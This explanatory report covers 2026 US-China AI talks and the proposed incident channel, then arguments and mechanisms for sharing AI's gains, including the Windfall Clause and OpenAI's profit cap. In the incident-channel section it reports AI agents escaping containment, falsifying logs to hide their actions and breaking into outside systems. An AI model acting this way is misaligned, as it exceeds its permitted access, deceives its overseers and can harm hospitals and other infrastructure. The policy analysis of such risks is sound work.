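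The American text matches this closely but calls the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House added that both sides had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to write "artificial intelligence". Since SI in American usage covers all AI, the name doesn't commit either government to discussing superintelligence in the usual sense.

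During the visit, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### What happened in Shenzhen

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted three days later that he hadn't said whether the incident channel was working yet.

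Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for always keeping it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that day that he opposed "globalist regulation". In Washington on November 20, he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start. Trump's two remarks are compatible, since he may be willing to make rules with Xi but not with a wider group of countries.

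Bessent gave a more specific account on the same day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways, and they don't mean the same thing:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This would cover a drone choosing a single target.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The drone might then be free to choose, if one target is a minor matter.
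- No major operation should start without a human being involved. On this version, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave the rest of the day to machines.

Only the first would greatly change how armies could use AI. Neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

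| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Official document, September | Official document, September |
| Channel for incidents | Official document, September | Official document, September |
| The term "super intelligence" | Official document: both sides will use it | Foreign ministry respects the American wording |
| Human control | Bessent on television: people take part in major military actions | Report of the leaders' meeting: Xi urges that AI stay under human control |
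| Common rules | Trump at a press briefing: "joint guardrails" | Foreign minister, September: jointly prevent misuse and abuse |

It is unclear whether officials held the separate November round that the September documents promised. Reports by Reuters, NPR and Bloomberg after the summit don't mention one. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as that round, which is how AFP's preview in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, had described the summit. If so, the round produced Xi's general call for human control and two American descriptions of understandings, but no published text on testing methods or the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

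### What an incident channel needs

Journalists have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but using it for an AI incident would take more preparation. An AI company would probably be the first to know about an incident, and it would have to tell its government before the government could tell anyone else. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries therefore need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The White House accord that six companies signed in September doesn't meet this need, because the reports it describes go to a committee of each company's own board.

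The governments also have to agree on which incidents count. Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings and many more of them, each revealing something about the sender's technology, while Chan's might produce a warning only after the hospital had shut down.

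A few days before the Shenzhen summit, Christopher LaRoche described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the danger that a country might be unable to tell an AI accident from an attack. Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing escape and break into the computers of a power company in Guangzhou, and a hospital there loses its electricity. Chinese engineers could trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia and still not know whether it was deliberate.

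The company has to notice the intrusion first, and it might be slow to discover where its agents had gone, since the escaped agents in OpenAI's July accident tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Its lawyers might then want to wait, because an early report could be used in a lawsuit. A legal duty to report within, say, an hour would settle that question. Under Triolo's threshold, the American government would warn Beijing as soon as it heard about the intrusion. Under Chan's, it could wait until 4 a.m., and it might not know about the hospital unless China told it.

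Next, the people at each end have to understand the message. A useful warning would list the network addresses the agents were using, the time they escaped and the signs an engineer could recognise them by. A diplomat couldn't check this against the power company's records, which is why Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. They could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks an incident touching nuclear command or equally critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Somebody would have to decide in advance whether one city's power supply qualifies.

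The two sides would also want to keep secrets. The agents may have used an unknown flaw in the power company's software, and American intelligence might prefer to keep that flaw for itself. China might not want to admit which of its systems had been open to attack. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The two sides could agree on a standard form for reporting what the other needs to know to stop the agents, without describing the model's design or the victim's defences.

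Beijing would have reason to doubt even a perfect message, because a country that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. The Americans could make their account more believable by shutting the agents down at a stated time while Chinese engineers watched the traffic stop, and by handing over a list of every machine the agents had entered. An attacker would be reluctant to give up that access. Earlier exchanges about small incidents would also help, because each side would know what an honest report from the other usually looks like.

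By mid-November the governments had publicly settled little of this. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. His proposal also suits American companies better than Chinese ones. OpenAI runs its models on computers it controls or rents and can see much of what they do. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so if a criminal in a third country downloaded one and lost control of it, its maker would probably not know to report it.

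### Why each side talks, and why it doubts the other

OpenAI's accident gave both governments a practical reason to talk. A commentary from CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the escaped agents. It also warns that competition may overshadow the dialogue unless the two governments bring their policies into line with their stated aims. Chan told AFP that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

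Export controls are still China's main complaint. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to the advanced chips they had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he led the talks. He sees no contradiction and says the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who suspected a trap in 2024 would see the timing as confirmation.

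The main American complaint is distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American systems this way, though it didn't accuse Beijing of endorsing them. It added that the copying deliberately strips out safety protections. In September, US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

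Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese companies stay close mainly by copying, they would run out of better models to copy soon after the Americans paused, and an American pause would be less risky than Amodei fears. If they could do most of the work themselves, they might overtake the Americans during a pause.

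The two governments also disagree about what they are racing towards. Chinese policy has favoured putting AI to use in factories, robots and other industries, and Sullivan thinks this is why Chinese negotiators found the American worries abstract. They can ask why China should help to stop something that only American companies are trying to build. Some Americans suspect that China is trying to build it too, and that the talk of applications is cover for what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described as "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". But Sheehan also said that money limits Chinese companies. In May, OpenAI was worth close to $800 billion, and the leading listed Chinese AI companies about $20 billion. This is good evidence that private Chinese firms can't match American spending, though it doesn't rule out a secret state project.

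Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks that China is behind because it lacks chips and that its leading laboratories know this. The Los Angeles Times suggests that Beijing could use this weakness to win concessions. Washington now believes that earlier agreements, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under President Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage. The worry is reasonable for a treaty that limits chips or training, because handicapping the leading country could greatly benefit its rival. It is much weaker for an incident channel, which would place little burden on the leading country and would be useful to it even if China were far behind.

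Chinese experts have mostly asked for modest steps. One scholar featured in the newsletter AI Safety in China wants the dialogue to focus on high-risk issues such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, and to set up incident reporting and early warning. This is close to Bessent's agenda. She also warns against citing security to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. The November chip rule does restrict cloud services.

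Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows, though he still considers dialogue useful for building confidence and understanding the risks. He is probably right about the limit, since the three meetings of 2026 produced agreements to communicate and neither government has so far given up any chips, models or training runs.

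### The United Nations, China's proposal and everyone else

After the Geneva meeting in 2024, China's State Council said that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and are supposed to summarise the research each year. The dialogue is an annual meeting at which every member state can speak. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

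Both bodies can inform governments but cannot order a country or company to act. Their mandate also excludes military AI, so they could not consider the understanding that Bessent described. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still help the bilateral talks by giving both sides a description of the risks that neither had written, but Trump's officials are unlikely to rely on it given the American vote.

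In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way to give developing countries a voice and a share of the technology. The proposal could appeal to governments with no AI companies and no access to the talks between Washington and Beijing. China would also gain influence over the agenda as the host and probably the largest contributor.

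The United States has preferred to work with selected partners. On November 15, 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The declaration is about protecting sensitive technology and securing supply chains, so its members are helping to maintain the American lead more than to limit AI. South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory and could use that position to ask for a say in safety rules. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are even harder to replace, did not sign.

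Countries other than the United States and China already bear some of the risk. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. The incident channel, as the American and Chinese governments describe it, links only their two countries and would not oblige either to warn Australia.

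## Should the gains belong to everyone? The common good principle

Most countries are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing and have no agreed claim on the profits from AI. Nick Bostrom proposed such a claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his common good principle, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could still keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest.

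The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, include a similar rule and a weaker one that AI should benefit "as many people as possible". In Conn's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (2018), the philosopher Patrick Lin objects that this kind of reasoning could justify harming a few people to help many. Bostrom's version is less open to that objection because it leaves nobody out.

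Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to make the idea acceptable to people who disagree about justice. However much someone cares about equality today, they argue, certain features of superintelligence should change how much weight that person gives it. They arrive at three tests for dividing the gains:

- Universal benefit: everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets a share.
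- Epsilon-magnanimity: if a tiny fraction of the world's resources would satisfy a goal that people oppose only because of its cost, the goal gets that fraction. (Epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity.)
- Continuity: society stays stable enough for people to rely on agreements and safety nets, and wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated or change hands at random.

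The last test partly protects the existing distribution of wealth, so it appeals more to people who already have some.

### Income, access and control

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Control can also be shared. Kenyans could receive part of an AI company's profits, have access to its best model in their clinics, or have some control through their government's vote on whether to release the next model. People can have one without the others. A customer who pays $20 a month has access but no share of the profits, and Anthropic's public shareholders own part of the company but can't outvote its founders.

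*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to material benefit, and treats a say in governance as a separate matter. Material benefit means goods or services that a person can use, so a free chatbot wouldn't count for the two billion people who have no internet connection. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share the benefits.

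### Everyone bears the risk

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence kills everyone, it will kill her too, so fairness requires that she get a reasonable share of the gains if it goes well. Someone has to arrange this beforehand, because nobody can compensate her after a catastrophe.

This argument covers rich and poor alike and doesn't depend on charity. The owner of a factory that might explode owes the neighbours compensation, whatever their nationality, but paying them isn't the same as getting their consent. Someone who would refuse a 10 percent risk of death for any amount of money has a claim to a say in the project, which a share of its income doesn't satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they impose on others, without crediting them for the benefits,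 could discourage useful work.

### Money does more for the poor

An extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a gift's value depends on the percentage it adds to someone's income. For a gift of $10,000, the gains are

ln(11,000 / 1,000) = 2.40 for someone on $1,000 a year, and

ln(110,000 / 100,000) = 0.095 for someone on $100,000.

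The gift is worth about 25 times as much to the poorer person, and dividing it among several poor people does even more good. If ten people on $1,000 received $1,000 each, they would gain a total of 6.93, almost three times as much as if one of them received the whole $10,000.

Transfers could also do good overall even if most of the money were lost along the way. Taking $10,000 from someone on $110,000 lowers that person's utility by 0.095, and giving just $100 to someone on $1,000 raises theirs by the same amount. So the transfer would do more harm than good only if more than 99 percent of the money were lost.

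The exact ratio depends on the formula. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, the gift would be worth 1,000 times as much to the poorer person, rather than 25 times. Under either formula, the calculation favours giving most to the poorest rather than equal shares to everyone. It also ignores who is entitled to the money and would equally justify taking a retired dentist's savings, so people who believe in property rights will want a further argument.

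Diminishing value also gives self-interested people a reason to share, as long as they don't know who will win. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of an income of $1 million, because their country builds superintelligence first, and a 90 percent chance of $20,000. The average is $118,000, but with logarithmic utility this person should accept any guaranteed income above about $30,000 instead. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore compare sharing to insurance. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. People have a better idea of who might win now than they did in 2020. Most leading developers are American, so an American has less self-interested reason to agree to share than a Nigerian does.

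### Generosity becomes cheap

Bostrom and his co-authors imagine an economy so productive that 5 percent of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. That economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, when the same 5 percent would have paid each person about $530. Reaching that size takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects the economy to double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

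In a world that rich, the important thing is that the owners of the wealth give something. If one country could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its income, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1 percent would matter far more than the difference between giving 0.1 percent and 10 percent. The same applies to other goals. A government that cared only slightly about animals might permit factory farming while meat was expensive and ban it once the country was rich enough, but a government that didn't care at all would never ban it.

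Low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay, though. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $0.9 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of world output, and richer countries haven't done it. Delivering the money would be harder than this sum suggests, but the example is a good reason to want a guaranteed minimum rather than rely on the winners' future goodwill.

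### A smaller prize for winning

A developer has less reason to cut corners if it gets a share of the gains even when it loses the race. In the 2013 race model, such sharing amounts to lower enmity, which makes the leader more careful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a joint body that would give countries safe AI in return for regulating their own developers, which would make the strategic consequences of falling behind less serious.

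A share of the income would do little to ease a government's fear of defeat. When Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won, he was talking about power, and a yearly payment from Beijing is unlikely to reassure him. Sharing access to superintelligence, or control over it, would address that fear more directly.

Using the gains as a reward also conflicts with the idea that everyone has a claim to them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing as a way to persuade countries behind the frontier to sign a treaty, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project whose benefits would be shared among the participating states. If every country received the same amount whether or not it signed, the gains would give none of them a reason to sign. But if only members received a share, the girl in Azerbaijan would lose hers whenever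 her government refused to join, although she would still bear the risk. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum and giving members a bonus would avoid the worst of this, but the incentive to join would be weaker.

### Preventing rule by a few

Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so machines that replaced most workers would probably make incomes less equal. Such machines could also make power less equal. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that a regime with automated police and surveillance could survive without support from the public or even most of the elite. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Conn quotes, says that if AI greatly extended human life, death would no longer remove dictators.

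Sharing income doesn't prevent any of this, because a regime could stop paying its critics. Wide access might help, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list it as a possible check on domination. But the danger is mainly a reason to share control. Bostrom and his co-authors think most people would rather be certain of power over their own lives than have a one-in-ten chance of power over ten people's lives. This is a good argument for guaranteed individual rights, but it doesn't show that every country needs a vote on every model.

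### The builders' claim

The people who build superintelligence will have worked hard and risked a lot of money, and property law normally lets owners keep what they earn. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the interests of authors and inventors as well as everyone's right to share in scientific progress. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that larger contributions can deserve larger rewards, and reject only the claim that builders may keep all the benefits.

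Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI companies depend on a "global tree of knowledge", which includes centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research, and the writing that models learn from. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people don't have to pay for benefits they merely happen to receive. If neighbours broadcast music over loudspeakers, a passer-by who enjoys it doesn't owe them a day's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies differ from the passer-by because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

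This argument is convincing that the companies owe a debt, but not that they owe it to everyone. A fishing family on a remote island may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace individual contributions, so paying everyone is the practical solution. A critic could say that ordinary taxes are just as practical. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention the older idea that natural resources belong to humanity in common, which would give the family a claim on the minerals in the chips.

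Catholic teaching contains a related principle, the universal destination of goods, which holds that God intended the earth's goods for everyone. *Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026), the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV, includes it among the principles of social doctrine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him applying it to AI, which he says tends to strengthen people who already have money, expertise and data. Those who don't accept common ownership can still accept the island family's claim because the family shares the risk with everyone else.

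### Incentives to invest

Investors pay for failures as well as successes, so taking part of their largest winnings could stop them from investing. If a company spends $100 billion on a 10 percent chance of earning $5 trillion, its expected return is $500 billion. A rule that took half of everything above $1 trillion would reduce this to $300 billion, still three times the cost. But if the chance of success were only 3 percent, the rule would reduce the expected return from $150 billion to $90 billion, which is less than the cost.

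Sharing the gains would therefore discourage investment in long shots more than in likely winners. Whether that is bad depends on how fast AI should advance. Bostrom and his co-authors want safe superintelligence early enough for people now alive to enjoy it, while supporters of a slower pace might welcome slightly less investment.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions to show why sharing matters. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, then kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and babies died in difficult births. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every carmaker use the patent for free. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. This example shows how much good sharing can do. But Volvo made its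 money from cars, and a seat belt costs far less to develop than a frontier model, so the example is weak evidence that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they had to give away.

### Citizens and foreigners

Many people think a government should look after its own citizens first, especially if AI has taken their jobs. By the income calculation, a gift of $10,000 is worth about six times as much to someone abroad on $1,000 a year as to an American on $20,000. A government would therefore prefer to spend the money at home only if it cared more than six times as much about each citizen as about each foreigner.

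Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody chooses where to be born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a rich country. They add that the present world economy fails even by the standards of philosophers who think people owe less to foreigners than to fellow citizens.

A preference for citizens is a fair reason to give foreigners less, but a poor reason to give them nothing when a very small share would transform their lives. It also does little to answer the argument from risk, because a government's right to spend its own money at home doesn't include a right to endanger people abroad.

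### Promises made in advance

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, also quoted in Conn, thinks people should declare that advanced AI "is not a private good" before they know who will have it. Agreement is easier then because nobody knows who will have to share the gains. But once there is a winner, it has the most to gain from breaking the promise and may be too powerful to punish. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that very rapid change could weaken existing agreements.

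A winner that has promised to share 0.1 percent of its income has little reason to cheat, but one that has promised half has a strong reason, so a modest guaranteed minimum is more believable than an equal division of everything. Promises to share control are harder to trust, since the winner would have to hand over the power that lets it break them. These doubts also weaken the hope that sharing would slow a race, because a government that expects the winner to cheat will keep racing.

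### The danger of spreading the capability

If everyone had the most capable models, terrorists would have them too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on dangerous knowledge and suggest providing useful tools and services instead. A clinic in Malawi, for instance, could use a model over the internet to diagnose patients while the provider blocked requests to design a pathogen. For similar reasons, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* accepts that a joint project may have to be selective about who takes part.

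The danger is a strong objection to publishing the models themselves, a weaker one to supervised access, and hardly an objection to sharing income. But supervised access is politically risky because the supplier can cut it off. If the supplier's government fell out with Malawi's, the clinic could lose its service overnight.

### Who gets the gains now

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Their share has not been below half in any full year since 1929, but it probably will be in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. By that measure, workers' share in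 the second quarter was the lowest since the Bureau's records began in 1947, as UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* reports.

| Measure of workers' share | Latest figure | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | About 58% in 1970 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | 60 to 65% in the decades before 2001 |

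Neither figure shows that AI caused the decline, which began decades before today's AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*). The economist Elise Gould mainly blames workers' weak bargaining power (Common Dreams, *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*). But Barr also said that the decline had been especially steep over the past year, and profits from the AI boom may be part of the reason.

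A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay, either. If total income grew by 4 percent while the workers' share fell from 50.6 to 49.6 percent, workers would still earn about 2 percent more. The workers' share also leaves out their income from stocks and pensions. For many Americans that is very little, because the richest tenth of households own nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half own 2 percent, according to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. If income from capital followed the ownership of wealth, the poorer half would get back $2 of every $100 that moved from wages to capital.

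Access to AI is much more equal than income from it. Barr says competition among AI companies has kept access fairly broad, and that small businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), he said AI might help workers with low and middle incomes the most. The labour share would leave out much of that benefit, because it doesn't count the value people get from a cheap service beyond what they pay. Control of AI is even less equal than income from it, as the example of Anthropic's founders shows.

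The American figures also do not measure how the gains are spreading between countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences which other countries benefit.

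## Ways to share the gains: the Windfall Clause, public funds and transfers between countries

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI developer would promise, long before it was rich, to give away part of its profits if they ever became a noticeable share of world output. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits Nick Bostrom with first suggesting such a promise. Politicians have since proposed collecting the money through public shareholdings or taxes, and other proposals would send part of the gains abroad.

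### What a company would owe

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set the payments in brackets, like those of an income tax. The rates are only an illustration, and they apply to annual profit before tax. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these amounts:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Part the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
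| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A developer that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total would be about $371 billion, or 12 percent of its profit. That is enough to give each person on Earth $45, or to cover about two-fifths of the cost of giving each person in the poorest tenth $3 a day for a year.

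In November 2026, Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261 billion, or about 0.22 percent of world output. Under the Windfall Clause, Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion, roughly half a percent of its profit. The true figure would be slightly higher, because the $65.3 billion is after tax. When the proposal appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. O'Keefe and his co-authors found no company in history whose profit had reached 1 percent of world output, and Nvidia would have to earn between four and five times as much to reach that level.

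Thresholds tied to world output would still make sense if AI made the whole economy much larger. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The small payments in the second bracket would give everyone some practice and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

### Why a company might sign

The promise is cheap if a company makes it early enough. O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of a windfall that starts in 2060 and obliges it to pay $488 billion a year from then on. Investors value distant costs less, so they discount each year's payment by a further 10 percent. The cost of signing in 2019 is then

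1% × ($488 billion / 0.1) × 0.9⁴¹ ≈ $0.65 billion,

which is about 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave away in 2015.

In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize it or tax it heavily. A Belgian company tried something similar in 1946. It had made so much money from Congolese uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

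The promise would no longer be cheap for today's leading developers. If a company had a 10 percent chance of the same windfall and only five years to wait, the formula would put the cost at $288 billion. O'Keefe and his co-authors foresaw this and called their project time-sensitive.

The higher cost also weakens the legal case for the promise. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, may give money away only if they can reasonably expect the company to benefit. O'Keefe and his co-authors think a court would judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, and $288 billion is much harder to justify than $0.65 billion. Anthropic has more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit.

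Signing the Windfall Clause could also put a company at a disadvantage, since investors would earn more from a rival that hadn't signed. One remedy is to issue new shares whose owners are paid before the charity. This would help the company raise capital but leave less for everyone else.

No developer is known to have signed the Windfall Clause. In early 2025, Clare and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give up profits above a threshold, and OpenAI has since dropped that rule. Anthropic's gift of 5 percent of its shares to a charitable fund doesn't depend on a windfall, but the percentage would stay the same however rich the company became.

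### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

American courts can enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return, particularly once others have relied on it. O'Keefe and his co-authors therefore expect the Windfall Clause to hold up in court. They also think shareholders would have only about three years after the signing to challenge it, so an investor who waited to object until the first large payment came due would probably be too late.

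However, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a developer might save money by breaking its promise. If it did so shortly before becoming rich, the charity would have to prove how much it had lost, and a judge might dismiss the coming windfall as "remote speculation" and award very little. If the developer owed $371 billion and saw a 40 percent chance that a court would make it pay in full, its expected bill would be $148 billion plus legal fees.

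The student suggests that the charity give something in return for the company's promise, so that a court could order the company to keep it. The contract could also promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, or have a panel of experts value the charity's loss. None of these is foolproof. For instance, the company would want sceptics on the panel because they would put a lower value on the loss.

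A company might also try to move its profits out of the clause's reach. Shifting them to a subsidiary wouldn't work if the contract covered the whole corporate group. Selling the technology to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much, since the sale price would count as profit. But the company could sell early, before the technology looked valuable enough to trigger large payments, and an English court wouldn't undo a sale to a buyer acting in good faith.

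A bigger gap is that a developer that spends its income on training the next model can dominate the market for years while reporting little profit. O'Keefe and his co-authors mention basing the payments on the company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. However, the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

Enforcement also depends on courts that can stand up to the company. A firm earning several percent of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations on Earth and could put pressure on judges and lawmakers. The proposal includes precautions, such as making the company pay the charity's legal costs and giving the charity any AI that would help the company in court. These measures would help the charity in a lawsuit, but not if the company could ignore the verdict.

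### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's experience suggests that a company may renegotiate a promise to share its profits long before any windfall arrives. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the cap and became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. It received about 26 percent of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

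Which arrangement is better for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, and leave aside the nonprofit's right to extra shares:

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
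| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new structure pays the nonprofit sooner and leaves it better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful. In the extreme case the cap was meant for, the nonprofit would get far less, though the extra shares would make up some of the difference.

OpenAI could make this change because the cap was part of its own structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, negotiated conditions and let it go ahead. Members of the public who might have benefited from the excess profits had no contract to enforce. A Windfall Clause would be harder to undo because an independent charity would have to agree. But the charity might accept lower payments if the company said it couldn't raise money otherwise. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest giving an outside group the right to sue the charity's managers if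 they neglect its purpose, which would make it riskier for them to accept lower payments.

### Who would spend the money

A charity that received $371 billion a year would have more to spend than all the rich countries together spent on foreign aid in 2024, which was about $210 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to run it. Experts could choose the projects that do the most good, a trust could hold the money for everyone alive, or specialist teams could use AI to work towards the United Nations' development goals.

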